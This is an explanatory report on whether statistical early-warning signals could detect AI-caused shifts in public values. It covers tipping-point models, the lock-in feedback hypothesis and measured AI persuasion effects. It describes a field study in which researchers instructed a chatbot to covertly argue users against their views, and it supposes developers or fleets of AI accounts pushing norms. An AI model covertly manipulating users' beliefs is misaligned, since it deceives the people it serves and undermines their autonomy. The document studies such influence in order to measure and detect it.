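# Can early-warning signals detect population-wide value drift caused by AI?

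## What early-warning signals measure and what value drift means

Early-warning signals are statistics that ecologists and climate scientists compute on a time series to judge whether a system is losing stability and may soon shift abruptly. The two most common are lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each observation and the one before it) and variance over time (how widely the series fluctuates). Researchers have looked for rises in them before past climate changes, in overfished stocks, and in brain recordings before epileptic seizures. The same statistics can be computed on the average answer to a survey question that a pollster repeats every week. If AI systems were about to cause a fast change in what a population values, the statistics might rise beforehand. That depends on what kind of change "value drift" is and why the two statistics rise before a shift.

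### Value drift

Value drift here means a lasting change in what a population holds to be good, right or important, caused at least partly by AI. The cause is part of the definition because values also change for other reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people and AI assistants whose values evolve together. The model includes both slow pressures, such as an ageing population, and abrupt outside shocks.

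Other writers use "value drift" differently. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, apply it to organisations that adopt AI, and *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies it to language models playing characters with assigned values. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) come closer to this report's meaning in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state that a system would not usually reach alone. They trace it from individual chatbot users to their families and friends, some of whom never use a chatbot, and then to whole populations. Their examples concern beliefs and standards of evidence more than values. Their definition also requires drift to be gradual, but an early-warning signal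 is useful only if the change, however slowly it builds, ends in an abrupt shift.

Values also differ from attitudes. An attitude has a particular object, such as a tax or a politician. A value is more abstract, and what matters is its importance relative to other values, such as how much weight someone gives to personal success against loyalty to family. That weight can shift for a moment without any lasting change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults read three real dilemmas in turn, write advice on each, and complete a values questionnaire after each piece of advice. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Straight after the chat, people's priorities had moved away from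 social and towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (SD, the change divided by the spread across people) relative to the readers. One task later, the difference was close to zero. The whole session typically took 29 minutes. A survey taken straight after the chat would have recorded a sizeable change in values even though no value drift had taken place.

Over longer periods, too, most of the movement in individual answers seems to be temporary. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study that interviewed some respondents three times, about two years apart. If changes of mind last, answers from neighbouring interviews should resemble each other more than answers from the first and third. If answers only fluctuate around a fixed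 baseline, the time between interviews should make no difference. Of 536 data sets, 71% fitted the fixed baseline better, 16% fitted lasting change better, and the rest were inconclusive. The method counts a question as changing even when only a few respondents have changed their views for good, so the 16% may overstate how common lasting change is. However, four years is a short period, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running studies, points to growing evidence that adults do change after major life transitions.

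A population's average can also move when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of the oldest tenth of a population agree with a statement, and 70% of the young people who replace them do. Once the replacement is complete, agreement across the whole population will have risen by four percentage points. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, contrast models in which adults keep updating their beliefs with models in which dispositions settle early in life. If the second kind is closer to the truth, large changes must come mostly from new generations. Children who grow up with chatbots might form different values because of them. AI would then be a cause, but the adult average would change only as these children grow up and older people die, which is far too slow to count as a sudden shift.

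How well analysts can tell these cases apart depends on the survey design. A panel survey follows the same people over time, so analysts can separate changes in people's views from changes in who makes up the population. A repeated cross-section uses the same questions with a new sample each time, so it shows only the combined effect of both.

### A ball in a valley

Early-warning signals depend on how quickly passing changes of opinion fade, although these changes are not themselves value drift. The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The ball's position represents the state of the system, for instance the share of people who agree with some statement. The bottom of the valley is the stable state, the level to which that share returns when left alone. A scandal or a widely read story pushes the ball up one side (a disturbance), and the slope brings it back (recovery). The recovery rate,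 r, measures how fast the ball returns. Near the bottom, the pull is proportional to the distance, so a deviation shrinks by the same proportion in each equal interval, and after time t a fraction exp(−r × t) of it remains.

As outside pressure slowly builds up, it flattens the valley. The ball still comes back after each push, but it takes longer. At a certain level of pressure, called the tipping point, the valley disappears and the ball rolls into another one. Critical slowing down is the fall of the recovery rate towards zero as the pressure approaches that level. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) note in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* that an ordinary disturbance can also throw the ball out of a shallow valley more easily, so the shift may come before the valley has completely disappeared.

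A standard equation puts numbers on this. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use a version of it in which the state x changes at the rate

x − x³ − p,

where p is the outside pressure. With no pressure there are two stable states, at x = 1 and x = −1, and near either of them the recovery rate, 3x² − 1, equals 2. Start the system at x = 1 and raise the pressure. At p = 0.3 the state has slipped to 0.79 and the recovery rate has dropped to 0.86. At p = 0.38 they stand at 0.63 and 0.19. Just past p = 0.385 the upper state no longer exists, and the system falls to about −1.15. Bringing the pressure back to 0.3 does not undo this, since the lower state survives until p falls below −0.385.

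At p = 0.3, the system has moved only a tenth of the distance it will eventually travel, but its recovery rate has fallen by more than half. The average moves slowly before the tipping point while stability declines faster, and an early warning depends on this difference. The difference exists only when pressure gradually erodes stability. A single large shock, or an abrupt and permanent change in outside conditions, can tip the system without its recovery slowing first.

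### Why autocorrelation and variance rise

The direct way to measure a system's recovery rate, r, is to disturb the system and time its return. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) points out that this is impractical for most natural systems. But nearly all of them undergo small disturbances all the time, and the pattern of the resulting fluctuations contains information about r.

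Let x now be the distance of the average from its stable state. Recovery pulls x back at the rate r × x, while independent random shocks arrive continuously with strength s. Without recovery, these shocks would add s² to the variance of x per unit of time. Both signals can be derived from these assumptions in a few lines.

Take autocorrelation first. Between one observation and the next, recovery shrinks the old deviation to exp(−r × interval) of its size, and new shocks come on top:

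next x = exp(−r × interval) × present x + new shocks.

The new shocks have nothing to do with the present x. All that links the two observations is the surviving fraction of the old deviation, and so

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−r × interval).

For the variance, consider a very short time dt. Recovery multiplies every deviation by 1 − r dt, and therefore multiplies the variance V by roughly 1 − 2r dt. It removes 2rV dt, while the shocks add s² dt. The variance settles where the two cancel, at 2rV = s², which gives

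variance over time = s²/(2r).

As r approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches one and the variance grows without limit.

Suppose a pollster asks the same question every week, and the recovery rate falls from 0.69 to 0.22 per week. Suppose also that, without recovery, a week of shocks would give the average a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, per week | 0.69 | 0.22 |
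| Time for half of a disturbance to fade | 1 week | about 3 weeks |
| Weekly lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance over time, in squared points | 0.72 | 2.27 |
| Typical fluctuation, in points | 0.85 | 1.5 |

If a news story lifts agreement by four points, a quarter of a point of that rise remains after four weeks in the first case, and 1.6 points remain in the second. The variance is roughly three times as large in the second case. Even then, a typical fluctuation is slightly smaller than the sampling error of a poll of 1,000 people, which is about 1.6 points.

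The formula in Scheffer and colleagues gives a smaller increase than the tripling. It assumes one disturbance of fixed size per interval, so the variance is s²/(1 − a²), where a is the autocorrelation, and going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises it only 2.1-fold. The tripling assumes that shocks arrive continuously. Shocks from early in the week have then partly faded by polling day, and they fade less when recovery is slow. Under the conversion in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025), the variance that each week's shocks contribute rises by a factor of 1.5, which accounts for the difference. The continuous version is more natural for opinion because news breaks every day of the week.

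Variance over time is easy to confuse with the spread across people, which is how much individuals differ at one moment. A country could split into two hostile camps while its average stayed the same. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the average had returned by the last questionnaire, but the spread of value profiles in the chat groups had shrunk relative to the control group by about 27% of its starting level. The derivation above applies only to the average.

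Early-warning signals also rest on assumptions about the shocks. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, stress that variance and autocorrelation are reliable indicators only if shocks are uncorrelated in time and constant in strength. Stronger shocks alone raise the variance, as *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) also notes. In the example, increasing s by about 77% would triple the variance with r still at 0.69. Autocorrelation would stay at 0.5, which is a good reason to want both signals to rise before believing either. Persistent shocks, such as a controversy that stays in the news for weeks, are harder to catch. With r = 0.69 and shocks that take a week to fade by half, Morr and Boers's formula gives a weekly autocorrelation of 0.85, which is higher than in the destabilised case even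 though the system has lost no stability.

The choice of variable can also matter. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) gives the ball momentum, so the system has both a position and a velocity. Near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of the position approaches one, while the autocorrelation of the velocity levels off below one. By analogy, one survey question might show slowing down where a related question does not.

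### Where the idea came from, and its appeal

The mathematics of sudden jumps between stable states first became popular in the 1970s, when René Thom developed catastrophe theory and Christopher Zeeman applied it to many subjects. According to *Tipping points in nature and society* (2020), lecture slides from the SFI Complex Systems Summer School, its proponents pushed it too far, and a prominent critique followed in 1977. A lasting result came in 1984, when Christian Wissel showed that an ecosystem near a threshold takes longer to return to equilibrium, in a characteristic way, and proposed using this to forecast where the threshold lies. Later researchers passively observed systems instead of deliberately disturbing them. Held and Kleinen found rising autocorrelation in a model of ocean circulation in 2004, and Carpenter and Brock found rising variance in a lake model in 2006. In 2009,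 Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this work and argued that the same signals should precede many kinds of abrupt change.

Two of the review's claims are attractive to anyone worried about AI's effect on public values. First, a system's state may change little before a tipping point, so fluctuations could reveal a risk that the average does not show. Second, the signals appear largely regardless of mechanism, so an analyst would not have to model how chatbots, feeds and conversations between friends combine to shift a population's values. The review also lists people's attitudes, which depend on those of their peers, among the systems where such transitions may occur.

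But Scheffer and colleagues recommend the signals for cases where there is already some reason to suspect a critical transition. Societies do not automatically meet that condition. *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014) warns that the valley picture may mislead when applied to societies, and notes that it played no part in the original sociological work on tipping. That work, from the 1950s, studied racial segregation in housing and the point at which each resident reacts to a change among the neighbours. Before applying the formulas above to public values, researchers therefore need to show that those values sit in something like a valley.

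## Which AI-driven value shifts would give a warning

Some norms do seem to return to their usual state after small disturbances, because people tend to follow what most others around them do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which a minority kept to a different convention from the rest of its group. Once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group, the whole group adopted its convention. A convention in an experiment is very different from a moral conviction, though, and the paper also notes that some norms change quickly while others stay fixed for very long periods, even when they do harm.

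A valley also doesn't guarantee a warning, because a population can leave it without the valley becoming shallower first. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) separates shifts that follow a loss of stability from shifts caused by random fluctuations and shifts that happen because conditions change too fast. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) lists seven tipping mechanisms. Five cases seem most relevant to AI and public values: slow pressure, a sudden jump in pressure, pressure that outpaces people's ability to adjust, a chance shock, and steady movement of the average.

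Only slow pressure fits the theory behind early-warning signals well. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list the theory's assumptions in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. The system must pass slowly through a point where its stable state becomes unstable. Random shocks must be small and simple, the data must be frequent and accurate enough, and the pressure must keep changing slowly in the same direction. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets these conditions.

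### Slow pressure towards a tipping point

Suppose nearly everyone believes that humans, rather than AI, should make medical decisions for other people. As AI advice becomes cheaper and better, people give up more by following this norm, but they still face disapproval if they break it. The norm holds as long as avoiding disapproval matters more to them than what they give up.

Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, modelled a similar contest for opinions about vaccines. Without its disease term, their equation is

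dx/dt = k·x(1 − x)(−w + d(2x − 1)).

Here x is the share of people who hold the norm, k is the speed at which people copy each other, w is the outside pressure against the norm, and d is the norm's strength. The equation includes the factor x(1 − x) because people change sides by meeting someone who disagrees, and such meetings are rare when almost everyone agrees. The term d(2x − 1) is the advantage of being in the majority, which favours the norm when more than half of people hold it and works against it when fewer than half do.

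Let y = 1 − x be the share of dissenters. When y is small, the equation reduces to dy/dt ≈ −k(d − w)y, so dissent fades at the recovery rate k(d − w) and stops fading when w reaches d. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real norm. They use k = 1 per week and d = 1, chosen to reproduce the polling example from the previous section.

| Pressure, w | Recovery rate, per week | Weekly lag-1 autocorrelation | Dissent needed to topple the norm |
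|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 34.5% |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | none, as no stable state remains | any |

The last column comes from x = (1 + w/d)/2, the level of agreement at which the two forces cancel. If agreement falls below that level, the norm collapses without any further push.

Early-warning signals are most useful in this case, because average agreement gives no warning. Apart from small fluctuations, it stays at 100% until the tipping point. The recovery rate, however, falls by two thirds as the outside pressure w rises from 0.31 to 0.78. If that rise takes two years and the pressure keeps growing at the same pace, the tipping point is still 49 weeks away. The collapse is also hard to reverse. Once nobody holds the norm, its absence stays stable until w falls below −1, which means that outside pressure has to favour the norm as strongly as it once opposed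 it.

Agreement cannot exceed 100%, so it can fluctuate only downwards. If its fluctuations are cut off at 100%, the weekly autocorrelation rises from about 0.2 to 0.6 instead of from 0.5 to 0.8, although the variance still triples. The signals can also indicate that stability is declining without giving a date for the tipping point, unless the analyst knows its type. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that for the type in the previous section's standard equation, steadily rising pressure makes the *square* of the recovery rate fall in a straight line near the end. In the norm equation, the rate itself falls in a straight line. An analyst who had the right data but assumed the wrong type would expect the norm to tip in about 12 weeks instead of 49.

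### A sudden jump in pressure

Now suppose a developer updates a model used by millions of people, and the new version treats the same norm as an outdated prejudice. The pressure jumps from 0.31 to 1.1 overnight. Until then, the recovery rate is 0.69 and the autocorrelation is 0.5, as in any quiet year. No statistic computed on past opinion could have risen beforehand, because the update that caused the jump had not yet happened.

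Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, make the same distinction for patients who come off antidepressants. Signals may appear if patients reduce the dose gradually, but not if they stop suddenly. The pressure on public attitudes has also changed suddenly before. *A theory of appropriateness* cites research that used the different dates on which US states legalised same-sex marriage to show that legalisation itself changed attitudes.

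AI could also produce a jump by adding participants. In the model from *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), a committed minority eventually converts everybody if it exceeds a critical size, but only a few others if it doesn't. A human movement usually needs years to recruit that many committed members, whereas an operator with enough convincing AI accounts might simulate them within days.

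There is still some time to reverse the update after the jump. If 1% of people dissent on the day of the update, agreement in the equation takes 14 weeks to fall from 99% to 90%, then only four more to fall to 50%. Restoring the old version within the first 17 weeks would save the norm, because dissent would still be below the 34.5% needed to overturn it at the old pressure. Du Plessis and colleagues call such a case a safe overshoot, meaning that the system crosses its threshold too briefly to tip.

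During those weeks autocorrelation and variance would probably rise, but a weekly survey would provide only 14 new observations before the fall in the average became obvious. Listing model release dates and watching the average closely would be more useful here than either statistic.

### Pressure that rises faster than people adjust

In the norm equation, full agreement remains the resting point whatever the pressure, but other values have a resting point that moves. The amount of privacy people expect, for instance, may depend on what everyday technology makes possible. People keep up with a resting point that moves slowly, but if it moves too fast, they can end up in a different state even though a stable state existed at every moment. In the ball-and-valley picture, the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways so fast that the ball is left on the slope.

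Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason why autocorrelation and variance should give useful predictions in such cases. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, found that both do rise, but late. In their equation, x changes at the rate

(x + c)² − 1,

where c sets the position of the valley. For any fixed c, the stable state is at −c − 1, the point of no return is at −c + 1, and the recovery rate at the bottom is 2.

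The rise is easiest to explain when c grows at a constant speed v. The population then trails behind the bottom of the valley, at the point where the pull matches the movement. There (x + c)² = 1 − v, and the recovery rate is 2√(1 − v), which falls from 1.41 at v = 0.5 to 0.63 at v = 0.9. At v = 1 the population can no longer keep up. Recovery slows because the pull increases less with distance higher up the slope, although the valley's shape has not changed.

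Few changes keep up a constant speed for long, so Ritchie and Sieber moved the valley in one burst, slightly below the critical speed, leaving random shocks to push the population out. When the valley was moving fastest, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The population was most likely to escape about 1.5 time units after the peak speed. If their recovery rate of 2 corresponds to the 0.69 per week of the polling example, 1.5 units are roughly four weeks. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated both statistics across all the paths the model could take, but a country follows only one path, and a pollster would have to recognise the rise from about four surveys.

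*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) suggests that a mismatch of speeds might arise between public opinion and political institutions. Opinion on social media moves quickly, and algorithms that maximise engagement speed it up further, while bureaucracies and political systems reform slowly. If policies track public opinion, faster shifts in opinion could tip the political system. The instability would then be in institutions, and a survey of citizens' values might miss it.

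### A chance shock

Random events can push a population out of a valley that is as deep as ever. An AI-generated scandal that everyone believes for a week might do this, and so might a disaster that people blame on an AI system. In the norm equation at w = 0.31, the event would have to turn 34.5% of people against the norm at once. The recovery rate just before the event would still be its usual 0.69. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that the value of early-warning signals is disputed for such shifts, because the system does not approach a tipping point beforehand. It also cites simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped purely by chance produced more false positives than usual. A rise in early-warning signals before a past upheaval therefore does not prove that stability was declining.

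Slow pressure makes chance shocks more dangerous. At w = 0.78, 11% dissent is enough to topple the norm. The signals would have risen by then, even if they could not predict the shock itself. Hastings and colleagues point out that several shocks, each too small to tip a system, may tip it together if they arrive faster than it recovers. At w = 0.31, an event that turns 20% of people against the norm does not topple it. But about 15% still dissent a week later, and a second event of the same size would then raise the total to 35%, just past the limit.

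AI might also make all everyday shocks to opinion somewhat stronger, for example by producing more persuasive or more alarming content about every news story. This can greatly increase the risk of a shift. In Ritchie and Sieber's equation with the valley at rest, the average wait for a chance escape is about π × exp(4/(3D)) time units, where D is the intensity of the shocks. Doubling D from 0.15 to 0.3 cuts the wait from about 23,000 units to about 270. The variance of the fluctuations roughly doubles, but autocorrelation hardly changes. An alarm that requires both to rise, in order to rule out stronger shocks, would therefore miss a real danger to any population that has another stable state to fall into.

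Fang and colleagues mention two other statistics that may help when the usual ones fail. One is skewness, which increases when extreme deviations occur mostly in one direction. The other is flickering, where the system jumps between two states before settling in the new one. In a weekly poll, agreement would repeatedly collapse for a few weeks and then return, which most observers would notice without any statistics.

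### Steady movement with no loss of stability

A gradual shift may be the most likely kind. Assistants that people consult every day and that lean slightly in one direction could move the population's average by a tenth of a percentage point a week, or about five points a year and 50 in a decade. Throughout, people whose views were moved by a news story would return to the average at that time as quickly as before. Helmich and colleagues expect no early-warning signals in this case, because the stable state moves without destabilising.

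A gradual change in values is still value drift if it lasts, but early-warning signals come before abrupt shifts, and here there is none. A simple plot of the average over time shows the change.

A trend can cause a false alarm in both statistics. Suppose the quiet case from the polling example, with a variance of 0.72 squared points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, also had a trend of 0.1 points a week. Over a year of weekly polls, the trend alone would add about 2.25 squared points to the variance. An analyst who forgot to remove it would find that the variance had quadrupled and the autocorrelation had risen to about 0.8, the same as in the destabilised case, even though the population was no closer to a tipping point.

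### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of how AI could produce a sudden and lasting change in public beliefs. It describes a feedback loop rather than a weakening valley. Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from people whom their answers have already influenced. Users treat the model as an independent source, and its developers treat the users as independent sources, so both count the same opinions repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this leads to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

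Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 human users, all estimating an unknown quantity. At each step, every user makes a noisy observation of it. Users do not talk to each other. The AI system combines their current beliefs, giving each a weight λ1, and broadcasts the result. Each user then adds this result to their own evidence with a weight λ2. A weight of 1 means full trust, and a weight of 0.1 means the receiver treats the sender's stated confidence as ten times too high.

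Consider what happens to confidence on one trip around the loop. The system adds up the confidence of N − 1 users at weight λ1, and each of them takes the total back at weight λ2. The trip multiplies the confidence in circulation by

(N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this product is below 1, the influence of any old opinion fades, and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, that influence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a constant rate. Chance errors in the first few observations then outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each setting. Beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9. At 1.0 they still tended towards it, but were held with too much confidence. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

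With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 0.1, so the loop does not require blind trust. Qiu and colleagues expect trust to shrink as the group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. An assistant with millions of users is therefore not necessarily far past the threshold. They also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from human opinion. The model assumes that a true answer exists. Questions of value may not have one, in which case the most natural reading of lock-in is that people stop learning from their own experience.

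A kind of slowing down does occur near the threshold. After each trip around the loop, half of a disturbance remains if the product is 0.5, and nine tenths if it is 0.9. But a weekly poll would probably not reveal this, because people in the model become more certain with every observation. New information therefore moves them less and less, and the average fluctuates less over time on both sides of the threshold.

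In a more lifelike version, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents received opinions from Reddit's "Change My View" forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model. They treated it as an expert, but it only summarised their own views. A larger model then placed each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. All four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the result held in eight runs.

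This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but we can infer little from it about how strongly people would respond. Every agent was a copy of one small model that was told to consult the authority and update its view, and no new evidence arrived from outside. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence, because a belief is locked in only if it persists despite facts that contradict it.

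### What happened in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts from users' messages and measured the size of the smallest branch that contained both. Scores run from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

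Diversity on these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Some of the difference might come from users moving certain tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

The second test examined the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If the loop matters, a version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of diversity. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the switching date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with data. Other measures of diversity supported this result for two of the switches and were unclear for the third.

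A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, conversation length and other differences. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Bends at the switching dates look more like the result of a series of small jumps in pressure than of slow pressure towards a tipping point. If that is right, an analyst would learn more by comparing opinion before and after each release than by waiting for autocorrelation to rise. But the evidence is still weak. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity drops when a new version is released. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests of the same kind, without changing anyone's beliefs. The topics people raise with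 a chatbot are also only loosely related to their values.

### Falling diversity and rising variance

Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, while the theory of critical slowing down predicts rising variance. These claims are compatible because diversity here means variation across people, while the theory is about variance over time.

Variance across people can fall while variance over time rises, and a shared AI system could cause both at once. If a million people's answers each fluctuate independently by ten points from week to week, the fluctuations cancel out and the average moves by only a hundredth of a point. If just 1% of the variance in their answers comes from a common source, such as an assistant they all use, the average fluctuates by a whole point. The same assistant may also be making their opinions more alike, which would lower the variance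 across people. In this example, variance over time would rise because people move together, not because they recover more slowly from disturbances, so autocorrelation would not change.

A population may fluctuate more as it leaves one stable set of values, and it fluctuates less once it has settled into a new set that is hard to leave. An analyst who began collecting data after lock-in had started might see spread and variance fall together and mistake this for a sign of health.

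A yes-or-no question cannot measure the spread of answers separately from the average, because if a share x agrees, the variance across people is x(1 − x). A monitor for lock-in therefore needs questions with graded answers, or several questions whose answers can be combined into a profile.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Lock-in can also mean that people fail to change when they otherwise would have. This is the version in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind. Each person in their model has a personal assistant that learns the person's values from past behaviour and, by acting on them, draws the person back towards them. The strength of this pull is α, which they call alignment strength. The assistant updates its picture of the user at a rate u, and the user adapts to changing circumstances at a rate e:

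change in the user's values = α × (assistant's picture − user's values) + e × (values that suit current conditions − user's values)

change in the assistant's picture = u × (user's values − assistant's picture).

In contrast to the model by Qiu and colleagues, this one has no threshold. The researchers prove that it is stable for all positive settings, so no amount of pull from the assistant can create a tipping point. What it does is delay adaptation. The recovery rates r are the two solutions of

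r² − (α + u + e)r + ue = 0,

and as α grows, the smaller solution approaches zero without ever reaching it. At first sight this resembles critical slowing down, and one might expect the usual signals to rise and cause a false alarm. Working out both statistics shows the opposite. The table uses the model's default values, u = 0.1 and e = 0.05 per step, and assumes that random shocks hit people's values directly.

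| Alignment strength, α | Slowest recovery rate, per step | Steps to close half the gap after conditions change | Variance over time, relative to no assistant | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 0.050 | 14 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 80 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

When a chance event shifts people's values, the assistant's memory still reflects the old ones, so its influence quickly pulls people back and fluctuations become smaller and shorter. When circumstances change permanently, the same memory slows adaptation, which takes almost six times as long with a strong assistant as with none. If everyone faces the same conditions, the influence of friends and neighbours cancels out of the population average, so these figures apply to a national poll as well as to one person.

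In the model, a population can even lose most of its diversity while its average value stays the same. In one example, two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1. As social influence grows relative to individual learning, both groups converge on a compromise that suits neither. If the groups are equally large, the average stays at 0 throughout.

People who keep their old values have not, strictly speaking, undergone value drift, but AI has still changed how public values develop. Judging by variance and autocorrelation, the population would appear to be becoming more stable. To detect the problem, researchers would have to measure how long opinion takes to adjust to a lasting change, such as a new law, and compare people who rely heavily on AI assistants with those who don't.

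## How far AI has been shown to move attitudes

The models in the previous section take the strength of AI's influence as given, but a monitor has to be designed for a shift of a particular size and speed. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes within minutes of a single conversation that the researchers arranged. These experiments show how persuasive a chatbot can be, but not how often it persuades people in everyday use.

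### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on everyday use comes from a field experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the eight-week experiment. For 1,422 of them, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

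The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), and the single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month for every adult, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. If a whole population had such an open conversation in the same week, 21 points would be a large shock. In the previous section's example, 11% dissent was enough to overturn a weakened norm. But the researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

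The covert effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

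Low exposure explains only part of the result. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these additional people, their attitudes moved by about 0.07 SD (0.034/0.51), only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, yet they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

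A monitor would rely on something like the experiment's weekly surveys, which showed no clear build-up. The seven weekly estimates lay between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, and none was statistically significant. Their standard errors were about 0.02, so a slow rise to 0.034 SD could have gone undetected. Taken at face value, a change of one percentage point in eight weeks is about an eighth of a point a week, close to the previous section's hypothetical steady drift. The surveys neither confirm nor rule out drift at that pace.

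The covert group's average opinion moved even less than 0.034 SD, because the chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards basic income and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. Weighted by the number of people on each side, these shifts raise average support by less than 0.01 SD and make opinions slightly more alike. A company that wanted to change public policy would presumably push everyone the same way, and then the average would move by the full effect.

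Such a company could also have its chatbot argue more forcefully, or train it to persuade rather than just instruct it to. But users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the covert group was more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

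### How quickly a push fades

Velez and colleagues came close to measuring a recovery rate directly in a side experiment they ran to test their platform before the main one. They randomly divided 4,423 people into two groups and paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot argued to one group that social media is good for mental health and gave the other a balanced account. Afterwards, the first group's attitudes were 0.168 SD more favourable than the second's. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

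The table compares the full set of measurements with a hypothetical effect that halves every four weeks. It starts at 0.173 instead of 0.168 because the researchers standardised this series slightly differently.

| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect, in SD | Expected if half fades every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
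| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

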